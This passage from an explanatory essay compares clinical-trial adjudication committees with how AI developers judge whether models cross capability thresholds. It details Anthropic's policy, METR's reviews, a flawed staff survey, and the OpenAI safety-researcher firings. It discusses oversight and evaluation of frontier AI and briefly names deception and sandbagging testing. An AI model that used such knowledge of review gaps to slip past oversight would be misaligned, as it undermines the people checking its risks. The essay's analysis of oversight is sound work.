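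A wide search for possible events produces many cases that turn out not to be events. Swollen ankles can be a sign of heart failure, but they usually have another cause. Trialists can reduce the work of reviewing these cases by using a short form to ask the local doctor extra questions, such as whether breathlessness was part of an asthma attack.

### What committees change on average

The largest comparison of local and central judgements is a Cochrane review, *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016), which combined 47 trials with 275,078 patients. For each trial, the review calculated the treatment effect as an odds ratio twice, once from the hospitals' judgements and once from the committee's, and divided the first by the second. For example, if the hospitals' odds ratio is 0.72 and the committee's is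 0.80, the result is 0.90. A result below 1 means the hospitals' judgements made the new treatment look better than the committee's did.

On average, adjudication committees made no difference to the estimated treatment effect (pooled ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.97 to 1.04). The results varied somewhat with who knew which treatment patients had received and how cases reached the committee.

| Local assessors | Cases the committee judged | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
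|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the treatment | Any | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Knew the treatment | Found independently of the local assessors | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
| Knew the treatment | Identified by the local assessors | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |

The three groups differed significantly (P = 0.03), but every interval includes 1, and the most striking ratio, 0.76, comes from only two trials. That ratio is what one would expect if doctors who know the treatment tend to favour the new one. The ten trials in the last row cannot rule out such bias, because any events that doctors failed to report among patients on the new treatment would be missing from both counts.

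Later studies mostly agree with the review. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) reports a pooled ratio of 1.02 (0.95 to 1.10) from 14 trials that counted strokes or a composite including stroke. Cancer trials may be an exception. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that local investigators tended to slightly overestimate the effect on progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse. However, only about half of the reports that described both kinds of assessment gave both results.

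### Why disagreements on single cases can cancel

Committees often disagree with local doctors about individual patients, even in trials where adjudication hardly changes the overall effect. In *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale*, local and central assessors gave stroke patients different disability scores in 25.8% of cases, but the three treatments looked similarly ineffective on either set of scores. In another stroke trial, reviewed by Godolphin and colleagues, local and central assessors agreed only 54% of the time on how likely the treatment was to have caused a serious adverse event.

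The invented trial below extends the earlier example, in which counting errors cancel between two arms. It has 1,000 patients in each arm, and the committee is always right. The local doctors miss 10% of real events and wrongly record an event in 2% of the patients who had none. In the last three rows, they know who got the new treatment and miss 20% of the real events in that arm.

| | Control | New treatment | Ratio |
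|---|---|---|---|
| Real events | 200 | 160 | 0.80 |
| Missed, treatment unknown | 20 | 16 | |
| Wrongly counted, treatment unknown | 16 | 17 | |
| **Local count, treatment unknown** | **196** | **161** | **0.82** |
| Missed, treatment known | 20 | 32 | |
| Wrongly counted, treatment known | 16 | 17 | |
| **Local count, treatment known** | **196** | **145** | **0.74** |

When the doctors don't know which treatment each patient received, they and the committee disagree about 69 patients, but the ratio moves only from 0.80 to 0.82. This is because missed events and false ones offset each other within each arm, and the remaining error is similar in both arms. If the doctors do know, 16 more errors, all in one arm, move the ratio to 0.74.

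The evenly spread errors do not cancel completely. Kahan and colleagues give a formula for the difference between the arms:

$$\text{observed difference} = \text{true difference} \times (1 - \varphi - \theta)$$

Here *φ* is the share of non-events that assessors wrongly count and *θ* is the share of events they miss. In the invented trial, the true difference of 4 percentage points shrinks to about 3.5. Random errors therefore make an effective treatment look weaker, but on average they don't make a useless one look effective.

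Godolphin and colleagues describe simulations of how much error it takes to change a trial's conclusion. If the errors favoured one arm, misclassifying about 2% to 6% of patients was enough. With random errors, a typical trial of 5,000 patients would have to misclassify about 65% of its events.

The committee isn't always right. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) examined seven trials with 46,691 patients. Depending on the trial, committees confirmed 62% to 88% of the hospital admissions for heart failure that local doctors had reported. But patients whose admissions the committee rejected were about as likely to die later as those whose admissions it confirmed. In one trial, compared with patients who had no reported admission, the risk of death was 5.7 times as high for patients with rejected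 admissions and 5.8 times as high for those with confirmed ones.

The committees may therefore have rejected real cases of illness because the paperwork was incomplete. Novartis sponsored all seven trials and employed several of the paper's authors, and a drug company would save money without the committees. Still, the death rates are hard to explain if most of the rejected cases were false alarms.

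### When the committee may change the verdict

Even if the average ratio is 1.00, the committee can change the result of a particular trial. A small shift can decide whether a result is statistically significant, and so whether a regulator approves the drug.

At the DCRI workshop, the cardiologist Chris O'Connor gave two examples from heart failure. In CHARM-Preserved, he argued, the local doctors' reports would probably have led to approval of the drug candesartan for one form of the disease, but the adjudicated result was not significant. PARAGON-HF narrowly missed significance on the committee's count, but its drug showed a significant benefit when the analysis included events that local doctors had reported. Adjudication made the new drug look worse in these two trials but better in PLATO, and the argument over PLATO has lasted more than fifteen years.

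### The PLATO trial

PLATO compared two drugs that prevent blood clots, ticagrelor and clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients with a heart attack or unstable angina in 43 countries. AstraZeneca, which makes ticagrelor, sponsored the trial. The composite endpoint was death from vascular causes, heart attack or stroke. Within a year, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor and 11.7% of those on clopidogrel had one of these events, a hazard ratio of 0.84. A 51-member committee that was not supposed to know who got which drug reviewed more than 10,000 possible events.

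*Doubts over landmark heart drug trial* (Doshi, 2024), a BMJ investigation, compared the local and final counts of heart attacks using FDA records. The trial's investigators had published their own comparison in *Ticagrelor effects on myocardial infarction and the impact of event adjudication*.

| Heart attacks | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi: local reports | 504 | 548 |
| Doshi: after adjudication | 504 | 593 |
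| Investigators: local reports | 580 | 618 |
| Investigators: committee's count | 610 | 689 |

Doshi counted patients, while the investigators counted heart attacks, including some that did not contribute to the composite endpoint. That may explain why their local totals differ. On Doshi's figures, the committee added 45 cases to the clopidogrel arm and none to the ticagrelor arm. On the investigators' figures, it added cases to both arms, but more than twice as many to the clopidogrel arm.

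Doshi also found 20 deaths whose cause the committee could not agree on, 17 of them in the clopidogrel arm. Some imbalance was likely because more patients died on clopidogrel, but one this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. In six of these cases, the final classification changed whether the death counted towards the composite, and all six changes favoured ticagrelor. Doshi suggested that the imbalance might mean the committee knew who had received which drug.

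In *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025) analysed the adjudication committee's decisions, which they obtained from the FDA through a lawsuit. The committee disagreed with the local doctors on 211 of the 1,878 events in the composite. By the researchers' count, about 139 of these disagreements favoured ticagrelor and 72 favoured clopidogrel. When they used only the local doctors' reports, the hazard ratio for the composite was 0.92 and no longer significant (P = 0.095).

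They put the odds of such an imbalance arising by chance at one in 485 trillion. That estimate is far too extreme, since 211 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about once in 200,000 tries. Such a split is still too rare to dismiss as luck, but a fair committee's decisions need not split evenly. If ticagrelor really prevents heart attacks, a committee that finds missed cases will find more of them among patients on clopidogrel.

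The paper's lead author, Victor Serebruany, brought a whistleblower lawsuit against AstraZeneca over the drug in 2012, and a co-author, Thomas Marciniak, was the FDA reviewer who recommended against approving it. They acknowledge that they have no proof that the committee was biased or knew which treatment each patient received.

The investigators reply that their committee found more heart attacks because it used blood results to identify cases that local doctors had not reported. They also describe the two sets of results as similar, with a hazard ratio for heart attacks of 0.84 on the committee's count and 0.88 on the local doctors' count, although only the committee's result was statistically significant.

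The US Justice Department opened an investigation in 2013 and closed it in 2014. It told Doshi that the allegations "lacked sufficient merit" for the government to join the lawsuit. The FDA's outside advisers had voted 7 to 1 in favour of ticagrelor, and the agency approved it in 2011 despite Marciniak's objections. The leaders of the trial and its committee did not answer Doshi's questions, and AstraZeneca referred him to a statement from 2014.

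The investigators' explanation accounts for why the committee counted extra heart attacks, but not fully for how they were split between the arms. If the committee had raised the ticagrelor count by the same proportion as the clopidogrel count, it would have added about 67 heart attacks to the ticagrelor arm instead of 30. Ticagrelor might be especially good at preventing the small heart attacks that local doctors miss, or the committee might have treated the arms differently. The published totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart. A new panel, properly blinded to treatment, could help by judging a sample of the original files, including cases that local doctors did not report.

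Ticagrelor's apparent benefit doesn't rest entirely on the committee's judgements. Death from any cause, which can be counted without deciding why a patient died, was also less common on ticagrelor (4.5% against 5.9%). Serebruany and colleagues accept that adjudication cannot explain this difference, though Doshi found that the published total had left out some deaths.

### Cost and selective adjudication

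Godolphin and colleagues estimated that adjudication in nine stroke trials cost from about £2,700 to £136,000 per trial, and an average of about £2,300 for each decision the committee changed.

At that price, correcting the 69 errors in the invented trial would cost about £158,000 and move the ratio from 0.82 to 0.80. The errors also make the effect harder to detect, and the trialists would need about 570 more patients to make up for them. Adding those patients would be cheaper than correcting the errors only if each patient cost less than about £280. This calculation assumes a perfect committee, but Wandel and colleagues found that real committees did not make the estimates more precise.

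The evidence supports using committees selectively. Seltzer and colleagues advise against adjudicating the standard composite of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke in blinded trials run by cardiologists. They recommend adjudication when other specialists run the trial, and say it may be worthwhile when doctors know which treatment each patient is getting or when the composite includes less clear-cut events, such as admission for heart failure. In one large trial run by non-cardiologists, local doctors and the committee disagreed about whether the cause was cardiovascular in almost half the deaths. A weakness of this selective approach is that trialists can't know in advance whether their result will be as close as PARAGON-HF's.

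Trialists can also send only some of the events within a trial to the committee. Seltzer and colleagues outline a scheme in which a reported heart attack would count automatically if it had both typical symptoms and a clear blood result. The committee would judge reports with only one of the two. It would also check a sample of patients who had suspicious signs but no reported heart attack, perhaps the first 50 and then one in ten. This check would help catch missed events, but a scheme designed only to save money might omit it.

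Software can adjudicate some events. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* describes a test on 1,597 possible events from DELIVER, a heart failure trial. A language-processing program agreed with the human adjudicators in 83% of cases. When people reviewed the cases the program flagged as uncertain, accuracy rose to 91% and manual work fell by 84%. Accuracy was measured against the original committee's decisions, so the program could have learned to repeat the committee's mistakes.

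## Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no equivalent of a clinical events committee. Their own employees collect the evidence about a model, and their executives or councils decide whether it has crossed a threshold. Outside evaluators test some models before release and have begun to review the companies' reasoning, but they cannot overrule a finding.

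### Decision rights at three developers

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assembles the evidence | Internal experts | Internal evaluation staff | Internal evaluation staff |
| Who recommends | Internal reviewers, usually with some outside feedback | Safety Advisory Group | Not spelled out |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An internal governance body |
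| Who can object | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, with limited formal powers | Board, which can reverse the decision | Not spelled out |

Anthropic presents the evidence in a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve, and the officer settles questions of interpretation. The officer can therefore help write a threshold, rule on what it means and judge whether a model has crossed it. In a drug trial, by contrast, Seltzer and colleagues would let the sponsor help with the definitions but not with the judging.

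The main outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with no financial interest in the company, who can appoint and remove some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined. The Trust and the board receive each risk report after the two executives have approved it. Anthropic needs their approval only if its case depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose.

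Anthropic's staff also have some power. At least 200 of them see the unredacted report, and they can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the test results, assesses which level the model has reached and recommends what to do next. It may consult outside experts but does not have to. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without waiting for the group. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. This gives the board a clearer right to object than Anthropic's policy gives its own, though any board can put pressure on a chief executive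 it can replace.

Google DeepMind's framework is the least specific of the three. The versions the company published in 2025 referred decisions to an "appropriate" governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council. An outsider cannot tell from that wording who would decide a close case or what would happen if two councils disagreed.

### When Anthropic must accept outside review

Version 3.4 requires outside review of a risk report only if the public version leaves out too much for readers to meaningfully judge the company's conclusions and Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research.

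The condition about crossing is circular because the policy requires a check of Anthropic's judgement only after Anthropic finds that a model has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, the policy does not require the review that might reveal the mistake. Trials have the same flaw when local doctors send a committee only the cases they already consider events.

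Suppose 100 models are over the threshold, the company recognises 80 of them, and outside reviewers would catch half of the 20 it missed. The number recognised rises to 90 if the reviewers check every model, but stays at 80 if they check only the models the company has already placed over the threshold, however good the reviewers are.

The two conditions also differ in who can invoke them. The board, the Trust, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can each declare a report heavily redacted, but the policy gives the board and the Trust no similar power to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

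Even a mandatory outside review comes after the executives have made their decision. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. It then asks for public comments within 30 days. The company has said it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust see the report.

Anthropic partly closed the gap on April 29, 2026, when version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. The Next Web noted that the Trust had not requested a review when the August report came out, and no request appears to have become public by early December. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should at least request a review of the next report.

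So far Anthropic has arranged reviews voluntarily. In a 2025 pilot, it showed METR and an internal stress-testing team everything it had removed from the public version of a sabotage risk report, and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

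### METR's review of the February 2026 report

The most instructive outside review concerns the automated research section of Anthropic's February report, where Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or the company's weaker models automating research was very low.

METR began its official review on March 6. Anthropic gave it material the public did not see: an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring its own pace of research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR also drew on an earlier review, for which the company had answered more than two dozen questions. For each main claim in Anthropic's argument, METR stated whether it agreed, and judged whether the reasoning held up and whether the company had supplied enough information. It graded problems as minor, significant or critical, with critical meaning severe enough to make METR disagree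 with the report's main conclusion.

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated, so its case depended mainly on the survey, which 16 employees answered. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR found several faults:

- The most reassuring answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 1% had to pick the same answer.
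- Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question.
- The survey told staff that it was a main input to ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Anthropic contacted only the employees with worrying answers, so it could correct those answers if they were mistaken, but not a mistaken "unlikely". METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five employees, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. It rated the follow-ups as a minor issue and the coarse answers as a significant one.

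METR also objected to the logic of the argument. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but AI could speed up progress dramatically without automating all of it. For example, models might run every experiment and analyse every result while people still chose the direction of the research.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. It based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report. The review is therefore less reassuring than METR's agreement suggests, because the evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

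On April 27, METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. The original covered the report as it then stood. The updated version accounted for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, which were to explain that one employee had not directly answered the question and to add the word "modest" to its description of improvements to the tools. METR dropped one significant issue and one minor issue from the updated version but did not change its main finding. In its summary, METR recommended that readers use the original.

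Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, and did neither. It had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto. But the review took 52 days, and by the end Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### A disputed crossing with nobody to settle it

Later in 2026, METR came closer to judging whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's August report, which covered models up to July 15, had put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic treats as an early warning.

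METR had investigated Anthropic's research in much more depth at the same time. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The threshold requires a doubling, which falls inside that interval, so the estimate does not settle whether the threshold was crossed.

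Anthropic's own position had changed by then. In its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted version. Based on the public text, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

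These judgements are similar, and a reasonable person could hold any of them. But under version 3.4 only the executives' view counts, and it also determines whether the next heavily redacted report must go to outside reviewers.

### What outside evaluators test

Several government institutes and private groups test frontier models, each with its own specialty.

| Evaluator | Main subjects |
|---|---|
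| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (government) | Cyberattacks, biology and other national security risks |
| UK AI Security Institute (government) | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, autonomy, strength of safeguards |
| Irregular | Cyberattacks |
| SecureBio | Biology |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sandbagging |
| METR | Automated AI research, autonomy, companies' arguments about risk |

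Outside evaluators usually report test results, which the developer then weighs against its own threshold. When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it said the institute would not aim to designate any AI system as safe. Irregular's tests of Astra supplied evidence for the Critical rating, but OpenAI decided the rating.

METR's pre-release work has similar limits. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Those questions are close to Anthropic's threshold, but METR specified that it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold. METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. This opinion bears directly on one condition of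 the threshold, but Anthropic can decide how much weight to give it.

Evaluators also get much of their evidence from the company they are evaluating. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on its own earlier research and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran a few of its own tests during 10 business days of access. METR did all three evaluations unpaid and drafted the summaries, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

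### The OpenAI dismissals and contact with reviewers

Reviewers who depend on interviews need employees who feel free to answer. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

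The researchers instead say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Korbak says the reason given was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He says talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

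OpenAI has not said publicly what information it means, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either three people who worked on safety misjudged what they could share, or employees can lose their jobs for talking to a reviewer. In both cases, other staff now have a reason to say less to METR. Written rules for each review, agreed in advance with the reviewer, would protect both legitimate secrets and the people who answer questions.

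### A committee for capability thresholds

The evidence from trials for an independent adjudication committee is not overwhelming, since adjudication did not change the average treatment effect. But errors that affect both arms of a trial similarly can cancel out, whereas a developer assessing its own model has no second arm, and it usually has a stake in the result. Independent judgement should therefore matter more for AI, though nobody has tested this.

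A committee could decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, using procedures adapted from those of clinical events committees in drug trials. No developer has adopted this design. The committee would have no say over safeguards, which the developer would still choose under its own framework. Similarly, a trial's committee decides whether a patient had a heart attack, but not whether the drug goes on sale.

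Before testing begins, the developer and the committee would agree on a charter that sets out how to read each condition, what evidence counts and how members vote. It would also settle known ambiguities, such as whether OpenAI's misalignment safeguards require long-range autonomy, and list what employees may tell reviewers.

Events that outsiders can check would trigger a review, regardless of what the developer had concluded. These could include a large jump on an agreed index of capabilities, a result that leaves it unclear whether the model has crossed the threshold, or an incident like the Hugging Face breach. The Trust, or an equivalent body elsewhere, could also start a review. The committee would also examine a random sample of the models that the developer considered clearly below the threshold, because crossings the developer missed would otherwise go undetected.

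Each case file would hold the results of every planned test, including abandoned ones, with details of the elicitation, relevant incidents and outside findings. It would also include employees' original survey answers and any later changes. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Opus 4.6 that five employees had first answered differently, but METR learned only through correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question.

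A good file matters because extra reviewers cannot make up for missing evidence. If five reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they are all right or all wrong together in half of all cases, because they rely on the same incomplete file, that falls to 87%.

Anthropic's policy already bars review organisations and individual reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, and bars the reviewers from close personal relationships with its staff. A committee should also bar its members from taking a job at the developer for some time after they serve. Members would serve fixed terms so that they could not be removed early for an unwelcome vote.

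Members would vote separately on each condition before discussing the case, and the committee would publish the votes with short reasons. In August, Anthropic published a review by its own model, Claude, of part of the company's risk report. According to The Next Web, readers learned from the review that the decision to raise the company's rating of misalignment risk "was genuinely contested inside the company". Readers should have been able to learn about that disagreement from a published record of the votes.

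The committee would have 30 days to decide, the period Anthropic already gives outside reviewers. The stricter safeguards would apply in the meantime and stay in place if the committee could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so a developer would gain nothing by supplying its evidence slowly.

### What blinding could mean

A committee judging whether an AI model has crossed a threshold could withhold facts that might sway its members, although there are no treatment arms to conceal as there are in a trial. Members do not need to know the planned release date, how much revenue depends on the model, or what the developer has provisionally concluded. Staff could also remove the names of the model and the company from the evidence they review.

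Removing names would work poorly for the most capable models, because an experienced reviewer could often guess the developer from the scores alone. Mixing in files on older models would help a little. If reviewers judged that an old model had crossed the threshold when everyone agreed it was far below it, the committee would at least know that its members were reading the definition too strictly or the evidence too loosely.

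Hiding the developer's own conclusion is easier and probably more valuable. A reviewer who starts from the raw results doesn't have to find a reason to disagree with "not crossed." Staff surveys could likewise omit headings that tell employees which threshold their estimates of a model's abilities will help rule out. METR recommended more neutral wording for this reason.

### Objections to outside judgement

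Much of the best evidence about a model is commercially valuable, so its developer may want to keep it secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redactions limit what readers can check, but METR could still make an independent judgement and publish its main conclusions, along with a table showing which important evidence it could not discuss.

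A committee could work in the same way. At least 200 Anthropic employees see each unredacted report, so five more readers would add at most 2.5% to the number of people who could leak it. The harder problem is that a good reviewer may work with several rival companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so a leak from METR could expose all four.

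Few people both understand frontier models well and have no stake in a company that builds them, whereas cardiology trials can recruit panel members from thousands of cardiologists. METR did not look closely at whether automated AI research gives early warning of danger in other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Separate panels for each kind of threshold would make recruiting easier, since a virologist would not also need to be able to judge the pace of AI research.

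AI models could do some of the checking. For the August review, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and it finished in 24 minutes. It found the section on misalignment candid overall but "more reassuring than the full record supports", and objected to the complete redaction of one incident. Anthropic called its criticisms fair. But the reviewer was a Claude model judging the risks of Claude models, a conflict it acknowledged at the start. A model like this could help find gaps in a case file, but it should not vote on whether a threshold has been crossed.

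METR published its view of Anthropic's July models 113 days after the date its finding applied to. A committee that took as long would often be judging models that the developer had already replaced. But OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to concluding that it was, so a committee with a 30-day limit need not be much slower than a developer's own process. To meet that limit, the committee would need the developer to prepare most of the case file during testing.

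Reviewers depend on the company for access, so one who gives harsh verdicts may not be invited back. METR's record is encouraging, since it criticised Anthropic's reasoning in the spring while the company held a veto. Anthropic also held a veto over a lighter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and again removed nothing. For METR's reports in November, Anthropic could instead redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

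Those terms are improving, but a company still grants them. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers whose success depends entirely on continued work with companies like Anthropic, but even a well-funded non-profit can't review anything without access. Developers could pay into a common fund and sign contracts lasting several years, which would make it harder to drop a critic after one unfavorable review. A legal right of access would protect reviewers better, because a developer could not withdraw it.

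## Reporting components and ranking them by severity

Once a committee has judged every event in a trial, the trialists should report the result for each component as well as for the composite, according to current guidelines. Some trialists also use methods that give more weight to the most severe events.

### The reporting rule

The COMPare team held journals to the CONSORT reporting guideline, which has a new version. According to the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, trialists should describe every component of a composite as a secondary outcome. For each one, they must report how many people they analysed, the result in each arm, and the size of the effect with a measure of its precision, such as a confidence interval. For yes-or-no outcomes, they should give both the relative and the absolute effect.

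One of the guideline's examples uses a composite endpoint of death or continuing dependence on oxygen in premature babies. This occurred in 38.2% of babies assigned to delayed treatment and 31.9% of those assigned to early treatment, a relative reduction of 16% and an absolute reduction of 6.3 percentage points. Readers would also need separate results for death and for oxygen dependence.

*Guidelines for Reporting Outcomes in Trial Reports* (Butcher, Monsour and colleagues, 2022) added 17 items on outcomes to the previous version of CONSORT. Trialists should define each component, explain how the components are combined, state who assessed each outcome, and give the cut-off whenever they turn a measurement into a yes or no. A note with the same title from ECRIN, a European research network, recommends using these items alongside the 2025 version of CONSORT. In the critical care review described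 earlier, only 65% of the trials fully reported every component.

### First events and all events

A list of components can still mislead readers who don't know how the trialists counted events. In the DREAM trial, 938 people developed diabetes and 63 died, which adds up to 1,001, but only 992 people reached the composite endpoint. Nine people developed diabetes and later died, so they were counted twice. A count of first events would include only 54 deaths.

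The gap can be much larger when one event often leads to another. In the invented trial below, each arm has 1,000 patients, and the drug prevents hospital admissions but not deaths.

| | Control | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Admission as first event | 100 | 60 |
| Death as first event | 20 | 36 |
| **Composite** | **120** | **96** |
| Patients ever admitted | 100 | 60 |
| Deaths at any time | 60 | 60 |
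| Admissions, including repeats | 150 | 85 |

Sixty patients die in each arm, but a reader who sees only first events would think the drug had raised deaths from 20 to 36. In the control arm, 40 of the 60 deaths follow an admission, so they do not count as first events. The drug prevents some of those admissions, so more of the deaths in the drug arm count as first events.

*Contemporary Chronic Limb-Threatening Ischemia Care in the United States*, a review of trial design, criticises first-event analysis for giving frequent non-fatal events more importance than later deaths. First-event counts are still worth publishing because only they add up to the composite, but readers also need the number of patients who had each event at any time. Under CONSORT, trialists reporting harms should already make clear whether they are counting people or events, and whether they include repeats.

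### The win ratio

Even with full reporting, the composite still treats a death and a hospital admission as equal. In 2012, Pocock and colleagues proposed the win ratio, which compares patients on the most serious outcome first. *Covariate Adjustment for the Win Odds* describes their rule for a heart failure trial. The trialists pair every treated patient with every control patient. In each pair, the patient who goes longer without dying of cardiovascular causes wins. If neither dies during the time both were followed, the one who goes longer without an admission for heart failure wins. If that doesn't separate them either, the pair is a tie.

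Suppose each arm has three patients, all followed for 24 months unless they die. That makes nine pairs. The table gives each pair's result for the drug and the outcome that decided it.

| | Control patient admitted in month 6 | Control patient died in month 9 | Control patient had no events |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug patient had no events** | Win (admission) | Win (death) | Tie |
| **Drug patient admitted in month 10** | Win (admission) | Win (death) | Loss (admission) |
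| **Drug patient died in month 15** | Loss (death) | Win (death) | Loss (death) |

The drug has five wins, three losses and one tie:

$$\text{win ratio} = \frac{\text{wins}}{\text{losses}} = \frac{5}{3} \approx 1.67$$

A ratio above 1 favours the drug. The bottom-left pair shows how the win ratio differs from a first-event analysis. The drug patient had no event until month 15 and the control patient had one in month 6, so a first-event analysis would favour the drug patient. In the win ratio, the pair counts as a loss for the drug because the drug patient died and the control patient did not.

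### What a win ratio can hide

**Ties.** The win ratio leaves out tied pairs, so it can look impressive even when most pairs tie. *Win statistics applied to registry-based randomized clinical trials* (2026) reanalysed five trials and found that 75% to 92% of pairs were ties. In one of them, a trial of flu vaccination after a heart attack, the win ratio was 1.40, but 88% of pairs tied. Vaccinated patients won about 7% of pairs and lost about 5%. The win odds, which count each tie as half a win and half a loss, were only 1.04. Ranking the outcomes also made little difference in that trial, since 1.40 is almost exactly the inverse of the ordinary hazard ratio, 0.72.

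Even when a composite endpoint ranks death first, less severe outcomes may determine most of the result. *The efficacy of finerenone on hierarchical composite endpoint analysed using win statistics* (2025) reports a win ratio of 1.17 (95% interval 1.04 to 1.32) for a heart failure drug after 24 months.

| Outcome that decided the pair | Drug wins | Drug loses | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
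| Cardiovascular death | 6.2% | 5.6% | 0.6 |
| Admissions for heart failure | 10.2% | 8.9% | 1.3 |
| Urgent visits for heart failure | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.7 |
| **All** | **17.8%** | **15.2%** | **2.6** |

Less than a quarter of the drug's advantage came from deaths. Urgent visits settled only 2.1% of pairs but contributed slightly more to the advantage than deaths did. Analysed separately, the effect on cardiovascular death could easily have been due to chance (hazard ratio 0.91, 0.74 to 1.11). Readers therefore need the breakdown by outcome as much as they do for an ordinary composite.

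**Follow-up time.** If the nine-pair trial had stopped at month 12, the drug patient who died in month 15 would have had no events. The drug would then have six wins, one loss and two ties, giving a win ratio of 6 instead of 1.67. *Win Ratios in Ophthalmology* (2026) explains that longer follow-up also changes how much each outcome affects the result, even if the ranking stays the same. After glaucoma surgery, abnormally low eye pressure usually appears early and resolves within months, while permanent vision loss is uncommon and happens late. In a longer trial, vision loss decides more of the pairs, so fewer are compared on the outcomes ranked below it.

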